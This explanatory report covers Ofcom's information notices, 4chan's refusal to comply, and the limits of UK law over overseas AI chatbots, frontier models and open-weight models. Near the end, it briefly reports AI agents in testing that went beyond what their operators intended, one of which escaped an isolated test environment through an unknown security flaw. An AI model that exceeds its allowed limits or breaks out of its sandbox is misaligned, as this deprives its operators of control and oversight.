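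Meta, TikTok and X lost their legal challenge to Ofcom's data demands on 30 October. The court rejected the argument that the demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*, describes the case as the first legal test of Ofcom's power to request data under the Act. TikTok said it was considering the judgment, and Meta said it was disappointed.

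Ofcom appears to have used the same power against 4chan. The Straits Times does not name the section of the Act, but it calls the demands "information notices", the Act's term for the kind of notice Ofcom sent 4chan under section 100. 4chan would have had an even weaker case on proportionality than the three companies, because Ofcom asked it for far less.

What the companies own in Britain explains much of the difference in their responses. Meta, TikTok and X have large businesses there, so if they ignored a notice, Ofcom could fine them and seize UK assets to collect the money. That gave them good reason to ask a British judge to cancel the notices. 4chan says it has nothing in Britain for Ofcom to seize, so it could ignore the notices and keep its money out of Ofcom's reach.

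The ruling therefore strengthens Ofcom mainly against companies it could already collect from. Meta is also challenging how Ofcom calculates fees and potential fines. The court had not ruled on that case by 30 October. The result may matter more to the largest companies, because it could affect how much they have to pay.

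## What does the case show about overseas AI services?

The Online Safety Act clearly covers a message board like 4chan, but many AI services fall outside it, so their providers have no safety duties for Ofcom to enforce. Whether UK rules reach an overseas AI service therefore depends first on what the service does, and then on where its provider holds its assets.

### Which AI services the Act covers

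The Act has no separate category for AI. It applies to user-to-user services and to search services such as Google and Bing, as Woodhouse explains in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The Act also has age-check rules for pornography. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot can fall within the Act if people use it to share content with each other, if it searches several websites or databases to answer a question, or if it can generate pornography. An AI-generated image that someone posts on social media counts as user content, just as a photograph would.

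A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* calls this a "legal loophole" and says Ofcom has confirmed it. This is odd because the same model could be covered when it searches the web but not when it answers without searching. The gap also affects many people, as Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts use among adults at two thirds.

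The government now has the power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services it does not cover, but does not seem to have used it yet. Two ministers proposed the power in March 2026, telling peers that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Under their proposal, the Secretary of State could extend the Act by regulations. Providers would then have to reduce the risk to UK users from illegal AI-generated content, and the risk of people using AI to commit the serious offences listed in the Act.

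Parliament passed the power that spring in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers could use it to amend any provision of the Online Safety Act as it relates to illegal AI-generated content, with less scrutiny from Parliament than a new Act would get. Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to ministers using such wide powers for this purpose. On 9 November, Graham Smith wrote that the power was already in the Online Safety Act, but he still described the extension to AI as a plan.

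Regulations would let Ofcom question more AI companies, but would not by themselves make it easier to collect fines from a company that refuses to answer.

### Rules for powerful models

Even with that extension, the Act would be about harm to users. It does not regulate how a company trains or tests a powerful model, or whether the company may release it.

No other UK law does so in general. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

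There is one narrow exception. The Crime and Policing Act outlaws AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act may go further, but lawyers' accounts are hard to reconcile. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the House of Lords added such an offence in March and that the government was expected to oppose it in the Commons.

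Two bills would reach further into AI development:

- **The Artificial Superintelligence Bill**, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. More than 70 MPs and peers backed it in September, but the government does not support it, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Its second reading was set for 13 November. A backbench bill rarely becomes law without government support.
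- **The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill** is a government bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and consultation would follow.

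Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the cyber amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer because a British energy company or data centre uses its model. Smith is a critic of the clause, and she describes much broader powers than Telecompaper does. It is unclear whether Parliament has accepted the amendment. If it has, a foreign AI company could one day ignore ministers as 4chan ignored Ofcom.

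### What Ofcom has done about AI services

Ofcom's largest AI case concerns Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early January 2026 people were reportedly using Grok to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, an Irish company with an American parent.

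X has since introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images, Katten reports. It also fixed a fault in its age checks that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom found this while examining evidence it had obtained under its formal powers, and says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

On 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the child protection duties without making a finding on them, but could return to them. After nine months, it had issued neither a provisional decision nor a fine. It promised another update before the end of the year.

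The case covers what happens on X, so X's duties do not apply if someone makes an illegal image with a separate chatbot and never posts it. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots that produce sexual deepfakes.

Two smaller cases fall under the rules on pornography. In one of them, Ofcom announced on 15 January 2026 that it was investigating Novi Ltd, which provides an AI service called Joi.com. Ofcom is examining whether the service has strong enough age checks and whether Novi ever assessed if children were likely to use it. No outcome appears to be public. The case is part of Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which opened a year before the investigation.

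Ofcom has also fined Itai Tech £50,000 for poor age checks on its "nudification" site, which uses AI to make clothed people appear naked. The fine was not for letting people make fake nude images of others, which is the main reason such sites are controversial.

| Provider | Location | AI service | Response to Ofcom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Ireland, with an American parent | Grok on X | Answered and changed the service | Investigation open, no findings |
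| Novi Ltd | Not given in Katten's account | Joi.com | Not known | No published outcome found |
| Itai Tech | Not given in Katten's account | Nudification site | Blocked UK visitors | £50,000 fine |

None of these providers is known to have defied Ofcom as 4chan did. Even when X resisted Ofcom's data demands, it challenged them in a British court, and so accepted the court's authority over it.

### How commentators read the 4chan case

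Byrne reads the case as proof that Ofcom cannot enforce its rules against American companies. He wrote in February 2026 that the attempt had "rather backfired" (*So the UK tried to enforce the Online Safety Act*, 2026). In *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website* (2025), he proposes that the law of the place where a website's server is located should govern the site. Applied to AI, this rule would exempt a chatbot running on American servers from British law, but would subject an American company to that law wherever it used a British data centre. Byrne says that lawyers have yet to adopt the rule widely.

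Katten's *A (Byrne &) Storm is Brewing* gives the opposite advice, telling overseas companies to engage with Ofcom and comply wherever they are based. It warns that some breaches are crimes, so staff who ignore Ofcom could be arrested if they travel to the UK. The firm also acknowledges obstacles to enforcement abroad. An international convention on enforcing foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, which may rule out Ofcom's fines, and foreign regulators are unlikely to help unless their own countries have similar laws.

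A reply in The Blaze's *The UK wants to enforce its censorship laws in the US* says that emailed demands from European regulators do not bind Americans, and that the law on this is largely settled. Calling it settled was too confident, because the Washington court later left open whether Ofcom's demands were valid. Katten also has an interest in the advice it gives, since the firm helps companies comply with the Act.

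In the article Hugo published, lawyers at Burges Salmon take a position between them. They say the dispute raises important questions about whether Ofcom can enforce the Act in practice against platforms with no UK presence, and suggest it could set a precedent for companies outside the United States too. However, the lawsuit ended on grounds of immunity, so it is a weak precedent on whether the fines are enforceable.

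Graham Smith wrote about extraterritoriality and the transatlantic dispute in February 2026 and returned to the subject briefly in November. He described the charge that British and EU laws overreach as a "US political perception"; his own criticism was of the Act's design.

All of these writers discuss websites, and very few people have applied the case to AI. City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* comes closest. It reports 4chan's refusal to pay alongside the government's plan to cover chatbots, but does not say what the refusal would mean for a chatbot's provider. MPs have raised the same difficulty without relying on the 4chan case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and are beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach".

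That last phrase is too strong for some of these firms, because several have offices and customers in Britain. The 4chan case suggests that this matters a great deal.

### Three kinds of AI provider

No commentator appears to have compared how different AI providers would fare against Ofcom. The comparison below is an inference from the 4chan case and Ofcom's existing powers. For the first two providers, it assumes that the Act covers the service.

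| Provider | Could Ofcom get information? | Could it collect a fine? | Could it block access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company with UK staff and paying customers | Yes, probably | Yes, from UK assets | Yes, but at a high cost to British users |
| Small app with no UK assets | Only if the provider chooses to answer | Probably not | Yes, though users could get round it |
| Model that anyone can download and run | Some, from the developer or the download site | Rarely, because there may be no breach | Only the download pages, not existing copies |

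A large AI company is in much the same position as Meta or TikTok, and would be more likely to challenge a demand in London than ignore it. Its British office might belong to a subsidiary while an American parent provides the chatbot, but the Act lets Ofcom hold related companies jointly liable in some circumstances.

Blocking would be harder to justify, because cutting off a leading chatbot could disrupt businesses and public services that depend on it. The company could also choose to withdraw from Britain, or threaten to. Elle Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and she attributes the delays to regulation. If she is right, strict enforcement could reduce Britain's access to new models, which would put more pressure on ministers than they face over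 4chan.

A small app with no UK assets is most like 4chan. If its provider is American, the rule against collecting foreign penalties could protect it in the same way.

Yet a small AI app may be easier to pressure than 4chan. Many such apps reach users through Apple's and Google's app stores and charge a subscription, so orders against the stores and payment firms could cost them most of their British income. Many also rent their model from a larger company. A service restriction order might be able to make that company stop supplying the app, but this is untested. Most small providers also lack a lawyer who will fight Ofcom for free. They may be more likely to leave the UK, as Itai Tech did, than to refuse, as 4chan did.

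The Act is hardest to apply to **a downloadable model**, usually called an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make the model work), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Someone who runs one privately at home is not providing a service, so Ofcom has nothing to regulate. If a company builds a public app on the model, Ofcom can treat that company like any other provider.

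Ofcom could send an information notice to the developer or the download site. The developer could describe its tests but would not know who was running the model or how they were using it. Blocking the download page would not affect copies already made. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the same point about control, and adds that Chinese developers increasingly release models for download. A rule for such models would have to take effect before release, when the UK has no power to intervene.

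### Why a refusal to answer matters for AI rules

Under the Online Safety Act, companies assess their own risks and Ofcom checks their assessments. Rules for powerful AI models often work the same way, because the developer knows the most about the model and has the best access to it. This works only if the company writes an honest assessment and gives it to the regulator.

Ofcom fined 4chan over its risk assessment even though 4chan handed nothing over. But Ofcom could visit the board and see that pornography was available without an age check. It can do some of this with AI services too. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* reports that in February and March 2026 Ofcom planned to test Grok using its own accounts and devices.

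Outside testing of this kind can find harms that show up in a public chatbot's answers, but it would miss much of what worries governments about powerful models. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended. One broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown security flaw. All the incidents happened during testing or development, where a regulator with an ordinary account could not have seen them. Ministers could describe them because OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported them.

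A company that said nothing would have left ministers with much less information, and the penalties in the 4chan case would have given it little reason to speak. Ofcom's fines for the later safety breaches were 20 times what 4chan owed for ignoring the notices. If a risk assessment is likely to reveal a serious breach, a company that can't be made to pay has little to lose by withholding it, and one that does pay might still owe less by staying silent.

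A regulator also has to check whether the answers it gets are adequate. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) examines whether Meta met its duties to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children. Even a company well within Ofcom's reach may have inadequate assessments. A regulator might need to repeat an AI developer's tests to check its assessments, which would require access to the model as well as the paperwork.
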